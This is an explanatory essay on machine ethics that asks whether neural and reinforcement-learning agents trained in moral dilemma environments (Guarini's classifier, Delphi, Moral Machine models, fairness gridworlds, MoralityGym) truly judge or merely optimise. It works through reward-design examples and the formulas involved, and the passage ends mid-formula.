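# Training artificial moral agents to judge in dilemma environments rather than optimise outputs

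## What it means for an artificial agent to judge

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that deals with the moral behaviour of machines. *Automating Moral Reasoning* (Slavkovik, 2022) describes its technical side as an attempt to treat moral reasoning as another cognitive task that a computer might take over. One line of this work trains neural agents in small simulated worlds, each built around a moral conflict, where they learn what to do or say. Some of these researchers distrust the usual way of training such agents because they think an agent that picks whatever scores highest on a measure its designer fixed beforehand may behave well but does not judge. Whether they are right depends on what judging is and on how these agents learn.

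### Agents, dilemmas and moral judgements

Computer scientists use the word "agent" for anything that takes in information about its environment and acts on that environment. A chess program is therefore an agent, as Slavkovik points out, even though it never sees or touches a board. An artificial moral agent, in the broad sense common in machine ethics, is an artificial system built so that moral considerations affect what it does or says. The term does not imply that the system is conscious or that anyone could hold it responsible. Philosophers often require more of a moral agent. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) sorts the competing uses. Some writers mean only a machine that operates where moral questions arise, and others revise the definition of moral agency so that machines fit it. A larger group keeps the traditional concept and asks whether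 a machine could meet it. Semler mostly takes this last approach and concludes that existing systems do not meet it, even if they are artificial moral agents in the broad sense.

A moral dilemma is a situation in which moral requirements conflict, so that every option breaches or sacrifices something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry gives an example from Aeschylus, in which Agamemnon ought to save his daughter and ought to lead the Greek army to Troy, but cannot do both. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes a dilemma for a robot carrying a parcel across a narrow bridge. Someone falls into the river and starts to drown, and another person is standing on the bridge in the robot's way. If the robot rushes to the rescue, it may knock that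 person into the water, and if it waits, the first may die. Dargasz uses "dilemma" in its everyday sense and leaves open whether such a case has a right answer.

A dilemma environment is a simulated world whose states, actions and consequences force a moral conflict on the agent. Many are gridworlds, where the agent moves across a grid one cell at a time.

People in machine ethics often apply the phrase "moral judgement" to any decision with moral significance, such as a risk score or a medical diagnosis. Sparks uses it more narrowly in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, a prize-winning entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. For Sparks, a moral judgement is about what is right or good, where those words are not just shorthand for some other property. An act may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" cannot just mean "keeps a promise", since calling the act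 right would then add nothing, and keeping a promise is sometimes wrong. Likewise, someone who took every moral question to be about total utility, and could not even wonder whether maximising utility was right, would not be making moral judgements on this account, however well they behaved.

Sparks also finds such judgements odd because they resemble beliefs, in that we try to get them right, and desires, in that they move us to act. Many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that no single mental state can do both. The important part for machines is the capacity that comes with this combination, which Sparks calls reflective distance. A person who wants to do something can step back from the wish, ask whether acting on it would be good, and let the answer change what they do. The answer may be mistaken, since Sparks requires only that the agent be able to question any of its motives in this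 way.

Not every philosopher would accept this demanding account. Some hold that moral judgements are just desires, or that moral facts are just natural facts, and on these views a machine might need to do less to count as judging. Sparks also concedes that it is unclear what could end the stepping back, or how reflecting on motives changes them.

### How these agents learn

Most of these agents learn in one of two ways, or in both. One is supervised learning, which starts from labelled examples. Semler gives the example of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", from which a model must learn a function that maps any picture to its label. In a moral version, the examples are descriptions of acts labelled "wrong" or "not wrong". The network turns each description into a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the label is "wrong", and a loss function measures how far that number is from the label.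 Suppose the annotators labelled an act as wrong, which counts as 1, and the network's output is 0.3. With squared error as the loss function, the loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If the output rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.04. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over many examples, whether or not the annotators were right.

Reinforcement learning does not use such labels. The agent is in some state (where it stands, what is near it), takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that the designer or the environment attaches to what has just happened. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, and taking the largest immediate reward may be a poor way to do that. Semler imagines a castaway who could fell a palm tree and have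 20 coconuts at once, but who does better by knocking down three a day with a stick, which yields 21 in a week.

Designers usually make later rewards count for less. The sum that the agent tries to maximise, the discounted return from time *t*, reads as follows in the notation of a University of Edinburgh course:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

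Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the next action, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that follows the third action is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 now. The sum also equals $R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state onwards, so an agent can learn from single steps without waiting for the story to end.

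A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward, discounted in this way, from taking a given action in a given state. In Q-learning the agent begins with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward *r* plus the highest value it now estimates for the new state *s′*) and its previous estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this difference each update corrects. During training, the agent occasionally takes a random action so that it does not settle too early on a mediocre strategy. After training, it normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values, and the method is called deep Q-learning.

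### A delivery robot and an injured person

A delivery robot passes an injured person three steps from its destination and can either drive on or stop. It receives a reward of 10 if the parcel arrives on time and nothing if it is late, and stopping would make it late. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

A delivery-only robot's sole reward is the 10 it gets for delivering. Its Q-value is 8.1 for driving on and 0 for stopping, so it drives on. This is not a malfunction, because no reward depends on the injury, which the designer's state representation may not even include.

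The designer of a rewarded robot adds a reward of 20 for stopping beside an injured person. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, the Q-value for stopping rises to 10 after one try, 15 after two and 17.5 after three, and settles near 20. The robot stops because this value is higher than 8.1.

The third design is a reason-based robot. It has the same Q-values as the delivery-only robot, 8.1 and 0. A separate component classifies what lies ahead as an injured person, treats that fact as a reason to stop, and removes driving on from the permitted actions, which leaves only stopping.

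The rewarded robot and the reason-based robot do the same thing, so observing one case cannot tell them apart or separate moral performance (doing what we approve of) from moral competence (doing it on the relevant grounds). Another case might. Suppose the customer now pays 30 for punctuality and nothing about the injured person changes. Driving on is then worth 0.81 × 30 = 24.3.

| Robot | What selects the action | Delivery pays 10 | Delivery pays 30 |
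|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery-only | Highest Q-value | Drives on (8.1 against 0) | Drives on (24.3 against 0) |
| Rewarded | Highest Q-value | Stops (20 against 8.1) | Drives on (24.3 against 20) |
| Reason-based | Highest Q-value among the actions its reasons permit | Stops | Stops |

The price of the delivery has no bearing on whether the person needs help, so it is disturbing that the rewarded robot changes course when the price changes. Dargasz says the robot lacks moral robustness, which requires that morally unimportant variations not produce morally important differences in behaviour.

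The designer can repair this fault by raising the reward for stopping. Dargasz describes a method for doing this, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which computes the smallest weight on the moral reward that makes every optimal policy also morally optimal as measured by that reward. In the example, any weight above about 1.22 is enough, since 1.22 × 20 just exceeds 24.3. The rewarded robot then stops in both cases, so its behaviour again matches that of the reason-based robot. A second case therefore helps tell the robots apart only if the designer has not already allowed for it. To find out how a robot chooses, one has to vary many features of the situation or examine the mechanism. The reason-based robot does not always behave better, since it drives on if its classifier fails to recognise an injured person in the dark.

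A late parcel breaches no moral requirement, so the robot does not yet face a dilemma. It would face one if the parcel held medicine that another patient urgently needed. The reason-based robot would then have two conflicting reasons and need a priority between them, which its builders can state and dispute. In the rewarded robot, the sizes of the rewards have already set that priority, perhaps without anyone noticing. Dargasz makes this complaint about moral rewards in general, and her own sketch of a reward function for the bridge shows how it can happen. It gives −1 for pushing a person into the water and +1 once everyone has been rescued, with a suggested discount factor of 0.99. Suppose that the drowning person dies if the robot waits, and that pushing past allows it to save everybody ten steps later. Leaving the delivery aside, pushing past is worth −1 + 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.10, and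 waiting is worth 0. The robot lets the person drown because of a discount factor that Dargasz recommends for technical reasons.

### Three senses of judging

Saying that an artificial agent judges may mean that it gives verdicts fitted to human ones, as a network trained on labelled acts does. The network's outputs can be useful and can extend to acts that no annotator considered. It is fair enough to call them learned judgements, meaning verdicts on what is right or better that a trained system reaches from features of the situation. Sparks thinks that predicting human verdicts falls well short of moral judgement. Such a system does not step back from its own motives, and it risks locking in the moral thinking of imperfect people from one time and place.

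A stronger claim is that the agent chooses because of morally relevant reasons that it represents. Semler separates acting for a moral reason from merely acting in accordance with one. A robot vacuum cleaner that avoids bumping into people is a good case of the latter, because it avoids chairs in the same way and for the same cause. A man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him also does what morality asks, but the joke's being wrong plays no part in it. Semler finds the same pattern in chatbots that developers train on human ratings of their answers. They decline to produce sexist text because raters marked such text down, and had the raters liked it, they would produce it. The architecture of Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, is an attempt at the stronger thing, since it binds a reinforcement learning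 agent to actions that conform with the normative reasons it has recognised. (A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action.)

The reason-based robot passes in a functional sense, because it represents the injury and that representation determines whether it stops or drives on, regardless of the reward for the delivery. Semler would also want the robot to recognise the reason as a moral one. A component that links "injured person" to "stop" gives no sign of this, since it could just as readily link "red parcel" to "stop". Experiments can examine only the functional sense, which is weaker than what we normally mean when we say that a person acted for a good reason.

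In the most demanding sense, an agent judges only if it can revise the standard it evaluates by. Sparks's reflective distance is judgment in this sense. An agent with a fixed reward function lacks it, because its Q-values predict reward and it has no way to ask whether that reward is worth pursuing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Sparks considers this more promising but still insufficient. With enough observation, such a machine might become certain of human preferences, but it should still be able to ask whether satisfying them is right, since whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or gender. Retraining by a designer does not qualify either, because the designer does the revising. Sparks offers no design for a machine that would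 meet the condition, but finds no reason to think one impossible.

### What selects the action, and who fixes the standard

All of these systems result from optimisation. Even the reason-based robot's engineers would most likely train its injury classifier by reducing a loss and its driving by maximising a reward. If a history of optimisation ruled out judging, no trained system could judge, and it is not obvious that people could. Semler considers the comparison with children, who learn from praise and scolding in a way that looks much like reinforcement. Children later become able to reflect critically on moral principles, and Semler doubts whether systems trained on patterns and ratings can do the same.

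Judging differs from output optimisation (choosing whatever output scores highest on a measure fixed by the designer) partly in whether the highest Q-value alone selects the action or a represented reason can override it. Sparks mentions the reward hypothesis, the assumption in reinforcement learning that any goal can be represented as the maximisation of a suitable reward. A critic could use this hypothesis to redescribe even the reason-based robot as an optimiser. The objection is strongest against agents meant to revise their own values.

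The other part concerns who sets the standard by which the agent's options count as better or worse. Slavkovik, following the philosopher James Moor, distinguishes implicit ethical agents, whose designers or operators have done all the evaluating for them, from explicit ones, which evaluate options partly for themselves, though still largely from information that people supply. Designers still influence an agent that learns from examples, because somebody has to choose who provides the examples of right and wrong. In reinforcement learning, somebody also has to specify the objective. The reason-based robot selects its action by a reason, but it did not determine what counts as a reason.

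## Neural networks trained on moral verdicts

In the oldest approach in this line of work, researchers use supervised learning to train a network on descriptions of cases paired with moral verdicts, then test it on new cases. There is no simulated world, and the network takes no actions. Some early researchers were less interested in building a moral machine than in the philosophical question of whether anyone could learn right from wrong from examples alone, without principles.

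### Killing and allowing to die

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not rest on general principles, though he thinks moral questions have right answers. When critics asked how anyone could learn the difference between right and wrong without such principles, Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how. In a 2013 article in *Topoi*, Guarini examined this suggestion with a small network he calls the Moral Case Classifier.

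In each of Guarini's cases, one of two people, Jack and Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. Guarini adds details from a set of six motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and eight consequences, such as freedom from an imposed burden. Each name, action, motive and consequence has its own vector (a list of numbers), and the network receives a case one phrase at a time. Eight input units receive each phrase and 24 hidden units process it. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden values and feed them back when the next phrase arrives, so by the end the hidden units represent the whole case. One output unit gives the verdict, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Training went much better when Guarini gave the network a target verdict for each fragment of a case as it came in, instead of one verdict at the end.

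Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Some cases follow a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die as permissible when it frees the agent from an imposed burden, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The training set had only four cases of each kind, but the network classified all 66 in the test set, 33 of each kind, in line with its training. It also classified the bare "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although Guarini had not directly trained it on such cases. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless vector and kept only the freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible".

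Guarini then looked at how the hidden units arranged the cases. The values of the 24 units make each case a point in a 24-dimensional space, and he measured how far a point lay from the permissible and the impermissible cases with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of a group of points and $S$ is the group's covariance matrix, which describes how widely the group spreads in each direction. Suppose a group has a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation between the two. A point 4 units to the right of the centre then has a distance of 1, while a point 3 units above the centre has a distance of 3.

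By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases, even though the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini's explanation is that killing counts towards impermissibility and freedom from a burden counts towards permissibility throughout the network, but freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units and the connections to the output reverse that balance.

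Guarini's case against thoroughgoing particularism rests on a distinction between total and contributory standards. A total standard, such as "killing is wrong" read without exceptions, settles the verdict whatever else is true. Under a contributory standard, killing counts against an act, but other features may outweigh it. Guarini allows the weight of a feature to vary with context. Planning may make a murder worse, yet make killing in a just war less bad by keeping it under control. He argues that if features did not tend to count for or against an act, a learner would have to store a verdict for every combination of features and could not judge a new one. He also imagines people trapped in a cave whose only exit is blocked by a large man. He argues that killing the man to get out is morally more like gravely wounding him than like asking him to move. This is hard to explain unless killing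 still counts against the act even when saving many lives outweighs it.

The argument works best against the extreme view that features contribute only as indivisible wholes. Dancy holds a more moderate view, in which features can have a default direction that context can reverse. The network's design also favours Guarini's reading, because separate vectors for "kills" and "freedom from an imposed burden" divide each case into parts before any learning begins. The standards he finds in the network also reflect the labels he gave it, and with the eight burden labels reversed, it might well have learned the opposite standard just as well. Guarini does not claim more than this for the network, which he describes as a low-level classifier without reasoning or reflection. He suggests that a higher-level process could one day make its implicit standards explicit and detect when they conflict with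 its verdicts.

### An agent evolved from moral data

Howard and Muntean wanted to build an agent on similar foundations. Their *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* starts from moral data, which describe how people typically behave, and dispositional traits, which are the agent's standing tendencies to act in certain ways. The agent learns from these and some background knowledge to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. It should then be able to predict a behaviour consistent with its training set in a new situation. The emphasis on traits brings the proposal close to virtue ethics, in which the question of an agent's character comes before the question of which acts are right.

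They recommend neuroevolution, which improves networks by selection. A programmer creates a population of networks with different weights and scores each one, for instance by how many moral cases it classifies correctly. The programmer then produces the next generation from the best networks, by making small random changes or mixing two parents' weights, and repeats the cycle. In NEAT, a version by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, mutations can also add units and connections, so the network's structure evolves along with its weights.

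Howard and Muntean present neuroevolution as a promising fit for their model. In *Artificial Moral Cognition* they add an example derived from Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, which has too few places for everyone in the water, and extend the model to NEAT, but they assess both only briefly. Their agent is therefore best treated as an illustrated proposal rather than a tested system. They hope such an agent would reach a certain level of autonomy. However, neuroevolution needs a score to select networks, and if that score is agreement with the moral data, it optimises for the same target as Guarini's training by a different method.

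### Predicting simulated participants in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, asked whether a deep network could learn to predict such choices. Their participants were simulated. Each had a list of weights *w* for features such as being young, being a doctor or crossing legally, and chose according to a formula from earlier work by Kim and colleagues:

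$$u_i = w^{\top}A\theta_i, \qquad P(\text{intervene}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_0)}}$$

The vector $\theta_i$ lists the characters and circumstances in option *i*, and the matrix *A* converts them into features. The participant's weights turn the features into a utility for each option, $u_1$ for intervening and $u_0$ for staying on course. If $u_1$ is 2.0 and $u_0$ is 1.2, the participant intervenes with a probability of about 0.69.

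Wiedeman and colleagues compared the network with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that weights are normally distributed across a population and combines that assumption with a participant's own answers to estimate that person's weights. They gave the Bayesian model the population's exact mean and covariance, which it would not have in practice. They created one population with normally distributed weights and five with increasingly skewed ones. Each population had 3,000 participants, 1,000 of them reserved for testing, and each participant faced 13 dilemmas. They trained the network on samples of 25 to 2,000 participants and gave it only the two options as input, with no information about who was choosing.

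It outperformed the Bayesian model when the weights were skewed, which violated the Bayesian model's assumption. The pattern also appeared in an abstract dilemma with 16 arbitrary features. A third method, which estimated each person's weights from their answers alone, did worse than the Bayesian model in every test, so making an assumption about the population helped even when the assumption was wrong.

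A formula generated the choices in these tests, so the results do not show that the network would predict real people equally well. The network also learned only the group's tendencies. Wiedeman and colleagues tried adjusting it with eight answers from an individual, but they found no significant benefit and dropped the step. Two participants with opposite values would therefore get the same prediction. No method could predict every choice, because the simulated participants chose partly at random. In the example above, even someone who knew the participant's exact weights would be right only 69% of the time.

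### Delphi

The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, a language model that gives verdicts on everyday situations. The Allen Institute for AI released it on 14 October 2021, with a paper and a public demo. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), people began posting Delphi's answers on social media almost immediately. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), described the system and its failures in more detail.

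Delphi started as a general language model with 11 billion parameters, which earlier researchers had trained further on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements they assembled from four existing datasets. Most of the judgements come from one dataset about everyday social norms. Given a description such as "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi classifies it as positive, negative or up to the individual, and gives a short verdict such as "It's bad". In a second mode, it agrees or disagrees with a moral statement. To give Delphi enough statements to disagree with, the researchers reversed existing judgements, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also yielded "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

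Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on examples that were not in its training data. GPT-3 reached 60.2%, or 82.8% with worked examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 reached 79.5% without them. Both GPT models are now old and were not trained on the Norm Bank, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a current model could do. It is also unclear what the 92.8% measures. The text describes it as agreement with the crowdworkers' labels, but the caption to the comparison with GPT-3 describes human annotators evaluating 1,000 test examples. Elsewhere, the paper describes a human evaluation in which three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and a plausible answer can differ from the one the original annotator gave.

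Delphi responds to context. Its verdict on killing a bear is "it's wrong", but killing a bear to save a child is "okay" and killing one to please a child is "wrong". Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this systematically. When they added context to a simple act, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, but by the same amount only 74.5% of the time. Much of its ability seems to come from the underlying language model, because training on only 0.1% of the examples was enough for 86.9% accuracy.

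Delphi fails in several ways. Nautilus magazine found that it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts. Its examples are running a red light because one is in a hurry, which should never be excused, and stealing to feed hungry children, which people also find hard to judge. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judged eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. They also say that it sometimes makes mistakes humans rarely make, and discuss the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example.

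### The objection from biased labels

A network that learns from verdicts also learns the prejudices behind them. If annotators think less of homeless people, training rewards the classifier for repeating their view. This is a practical concern for the Norm Bank, whose annotators were mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3% overall, but 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore come from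 ambiguity, because saying that people have a right can also describe how others treat them. But even with the new wording, Delphi still made errors on some statements about homeless people and people from North Korea.

One reply is that the alternatives are worse. Researchers who write moral rules into a machine impose their own values, whereas using a large collection of other people's judgements leaves less to their discretion. Jiang and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that studying people's judgements about many cases might reveal the patterns in their moral thinking. They admit that some value-laden choices remain. The choice of annotators matters because crowdsourcing limits the influence of the researchers' values by giving more influence to the annotators' values.

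Jiang and colleagues stress that Delphi describes moral opinion and does not prescribe it, and that they release the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. This position is convincing as long as people read "it's wrong" as "these annotators would probably call it wrong", but less so once the verdicts guide another system. Jiang and colleagues themselves used Delphi's predictions as a standard for choosing the more morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories.

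A more practical response is to improve the data. The researchers took 78,131 queries from the public demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and asked annotators to correct Delphi's answers. Delphi+, a new version also trained on the corrected answers, made errors on 0.7% of the rights statements, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. The researchers also call for broader groups of annotators, which would help. They argue that societies agree on more moral matters than sceptics suppose. Where societies do disagree, though, collecting more labels only documents the disagreement.

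The most ambitious reply combines learned verdicts with explicit rules. Rawls later argued that moral theory must correct principles in the light of judgements and judgements in the light of principles. In that spirit, the Delphi-Hybrid system breaks a situation into parts, paraphrases it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It adds verdicts from rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and marks which verdicts contradict one another. An algorithm then looks for the largest set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions, and a majority vote within that set decides the final verdict. For "mass genocide for greater good", that verdict is negative. Compared with Delphi, the hybrid gained 3.7% in accuracy on morally charged queries from the demo and lost 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

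The hybrid lets people see which verdicts produced an answer and change a rule they reject, but it does not revise its own standard. The researchers chose Gert's principles without endorsing them, and weighted the different verdicts according to results on development data. The bias test also relied on an outside standard. To call Delphi's answers biased, Jiang and colleagues had to assume that every group should have every right, which they took from the Declaration and not from the Norm Bank. An agent needs its own standard of this kind to criticise its teachers, and training it to agree with their labels does not obviously provide one.

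### Verdicts without consequences

Even with unbiased labels, a classifier would still be optimising agreement with human verdicts, so it can give learned judgements in the weakest sense described earlier. Guarini's network comes a little closer to judging on represented reasons, because killing and freedom from a burden each have an identifiable effect on its output. But only Guarini's choice ties the vector for "kills" to killing, so the earlier doubt about whether the reason-based robot recognises a moral reason also applies to this network.

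A classifier also faces no consequences of its verdicts. If it approves of a killing, nobody dies, and the next case is unaffected. Accuracy counts a serious mistake the same as a minor one. A system that is 92.8% accurate makes 72 errors in 1,000 cases, whether they concern unanswered phone calls or murders. Designers could give grave cases more weight, but then they would be deciding in advance how much each mistake matters. Researchers still measure success this way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of large language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on curated scenarios.

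A verdict may also not be enough to act on in a dilemma. A classifier that assesses one act at a time can label both options wrong, perhaps correctly, and leave the agent with no basis for choosing between them. The Moral Machine network avoids this because its output is a choice between two options, but it makes only one choice and receives no input about the situation that results. A classifier's verdicts have effects only if someone connects it to a system that acts, as researchers did when they used Delphi to steer an agent away from harmful actions in a text-based game.

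## How a dilemma becomes an environment in moral gridworlds and MoralityGym

Before a learning algorithm can train an agent on a moral conflict, someone has to turn the conflict into states, actions and rewards. Much of what the agent can learn depends on how they do this. In 2020 the philosopher Julia Haas proposed starting with what she called moral gridworlds.

### Fairness on a grid

Haas wanted to model moral cognition in people as well as in machines. She thinks the mind is evaluative, meaning roughly that it works by assigning values to things and choosing between them. Reinforcement learning involves a similar process, so she hoped to use its principles to study how people make moral decisions, and then apply the findings to the design of artificial agents. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, an article about a seminar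 she gave, we can revisit the old assumption about whether artificial agents can have moral cognition if the evidence supports this picture of the mind. The article treats whether designers should build morality into AI as a separate question.

Haas's main example is fairness. In the Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. People often turn down low offers even though a little money is better than none, which suggests they care about fair treatment. Haas described a gridworld in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. The game already supplies a benchmark of human behaviour, so she did not need a theory of what fairness is. If an agent's behaviour matched that benchmark, researchers could look inside the agent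 for clues about how fairness works.

A grid is convenient because it has few enough states for a researcher to know them all, and the researcher can change one detail and leave the rest alone. Deciding what to reward is harder. Suppose two players divide 10 coins, and the responder accepts an offer of 1 coin 10% of the time, 3 coins 50% of the time and 5 coins 95% of the time. A proposer rewarded only for the coins it keeps can expect 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 coins from the lowest offer, 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 from the middle one and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 from the highest, so it learns to offer half. Now change the rules so that a responder who refuses gives up only their own share. The proposer can expect 9, 7 or 5 coins, and it learns to offer 1. It made the fair offer under the first rules only because a refusal would have lost it its own coins. For the agent to value fairness for its own sake, the designer has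 to reward fairness separately and decide how many coins it is worth.

Haas's gridworld was a theoretical proposal, but *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) describes agents that learned about fairness by playing the Ultimatum Game. Because collecting feedback from real people is slow and expensive, the agents played against a cognitive model, a program that imitates human responses, and learned to adapt their behaviour to it. The model's responses therefore become part of the moral standard, and if it accepts offers that real people would find insulting, the agent learns that such offers are fine.

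### The PushOrSwitch scenario

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents harsher conflicts than how to split a sum of money. Its 98 environments are based on the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push somebody into the trolley's path. Many people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing somebody, even though both actions sacrifice one person to save five.

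The 98 environments combine 11 grid layouts with different mixes of humans, animals and robots. MoralityGym's documentation groups the scenarios into switch variants, push variants and combinations that offer more than one way to intervene.

In PushOrSwitch, one of the combinations, the agent is a robot that starts near a lever and has to reach a green square. In the version Rosen and colleagues use as their example, a trolley is coming, and there are five people on the main track, two on a side track, and one bystander next to the main track.

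At each timestep the agent chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay or interact. The trolley advances whatever the agent does. The effect of "interact" depends on what is in the neighbouring cell. Next to a lever, the agent flips it, and next to a person, it pushes that person one cell away. This gives the agent three courses of action:

- It can do nothing about the trolley and walk to the green square. The trolley kills the five people on the main track.
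- It can flip the switch before the trolley reaches the junction. The trolley turns onto the side track and kills two people.
- It can push the bystander onto the main track. The trolley kills the bystander and stops, and the other five survive.

Each of these takes the agent more than one move. To push the bystander, it has to stand in the right cell at the right time, facing them so that the push lands them on the track. If it reaches the lever one step too late, the result is the same as if it had never tried, so five deaths may reflect poor timing rather than indifference.

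The agent also has an ordinary task, which is to reach the green square. It receives 100 for getting there, −100 if a trolley hits it, and a small penalty for each step. Rosen and colleagues give this penalty as −1 in their main text and −0.1 in an appendix. Researchers can change all these values. Nobody else's death affects this reward. Suppose the direct route takes six moves and using the lever adds two more actions. With the smaller penalty, the agent loses 0.1 for every action except the last, which earns 100. Before discounting, walking straight to the goal earns 99.5 in total, and using the lever on the way earns 99.3. An agent that maximises this reward therefore has a small reason to leave the lever alone.

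### The choices behind the scenario

Here the agent observes a list of values instead of a picture. The list can include the agent's position, the position and type of each character, the position of the trolley, and the current setting of the lever and the switch. The agent can't observe the rails, so it can discover only by trial that the lever sends the trolley towards two other people. The list also includes whether a trolley has hit each character, but no entry marks this as bad.

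A second choice is who exists in this world and what they are like. Several people in one place count as a single entity with a quantity, so the group on the main track is one "human" entry with the number 5. The people on the tracks have no ages, families or opinions. If you think it matters whether the bystander agreed to the risk, or whether the two people on the side track were trespassing, no amount of training will let this agent take that into account.

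Rosen and colleagues also made the outcomes certain. The trolleys follow fixed paths that only the switches can change, so the same actions always lead to the same deaths. The agent learns these outcomes through repetition. In most of the experiments it trained for a million steps, enough to kill the same five people thousands of times. A person would face such a choice at most once, and so could not learn what the lever does by trial and error.

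The length of an episode determines which consequences count. An episode ends once every trolley has stopped and the agent has either reached its goal or been in a collision, or when time runs out. The trolley keeps moving after the agent reaches the green square, so the agent cannot avoid responsibility for the deaths by getting there quickly. But each episode starts from scratch, which leaves out later consequences such as relatives' grief or reduced trust in the robot.

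Perhaps the most useful choice in MoralityGym was to keep moral scoring separate from the task reward. MoralityGym follows Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. After each step, the program returns the new state, the reward and a separate record of morally relevant events, such as the agent pushing someone. It can calculate a moral cost from these events, which researchers can use in training or ignore until the evaluation. They can therefore detect when an agent completes its task perfectly but behaves terribly, which a single combined score would hide. They can also change the moral standard without rebuilding the world. The code is similarly modular, and the developer documentation lists separate files for the rules of movement, the entities, the events and the scenario.

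### Ranking the norms

Rosen and colleagues express moral standards as Morality Chains, which are lists of norms in strict order of priority. A norm *N* has four parts, $\langle \phi, \rho_\phi, f, \mathcal{D} \rangle$. The signature $\phi$ labels the pattern the norm is about, such as the agent harming someone by pushing them. The adherence function $\rho_\phi(\pi)$ measures how strongly a policy $\pi$ exhibits this pattern on average, from 0 to 1. The force *f* is a whole number that sets the norm's priority, and no two norms in a chain may have the same force. $\mathcal{D}$ is true if the norm prescribes the pattern and false if it prohibits it.

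A policy's score on one norm is its morality function:

$$M_N(\pi) = \begin{cases} \rho_\phi(\pi) & \text{if the norm prescribes the pattern} \\ 1-\rho_\phi(\pi) & \text{if the norm prohibits it} \end{cases}$$

So 1 is the best possible score in either case. A chain $(N_1, \dots, N_k)$ puts the norm with the greatest force first. The Morality Metric then combines the scores into a weighted average:

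$$\mathcal{M}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i M_{N_i}(\pi)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\right)$$

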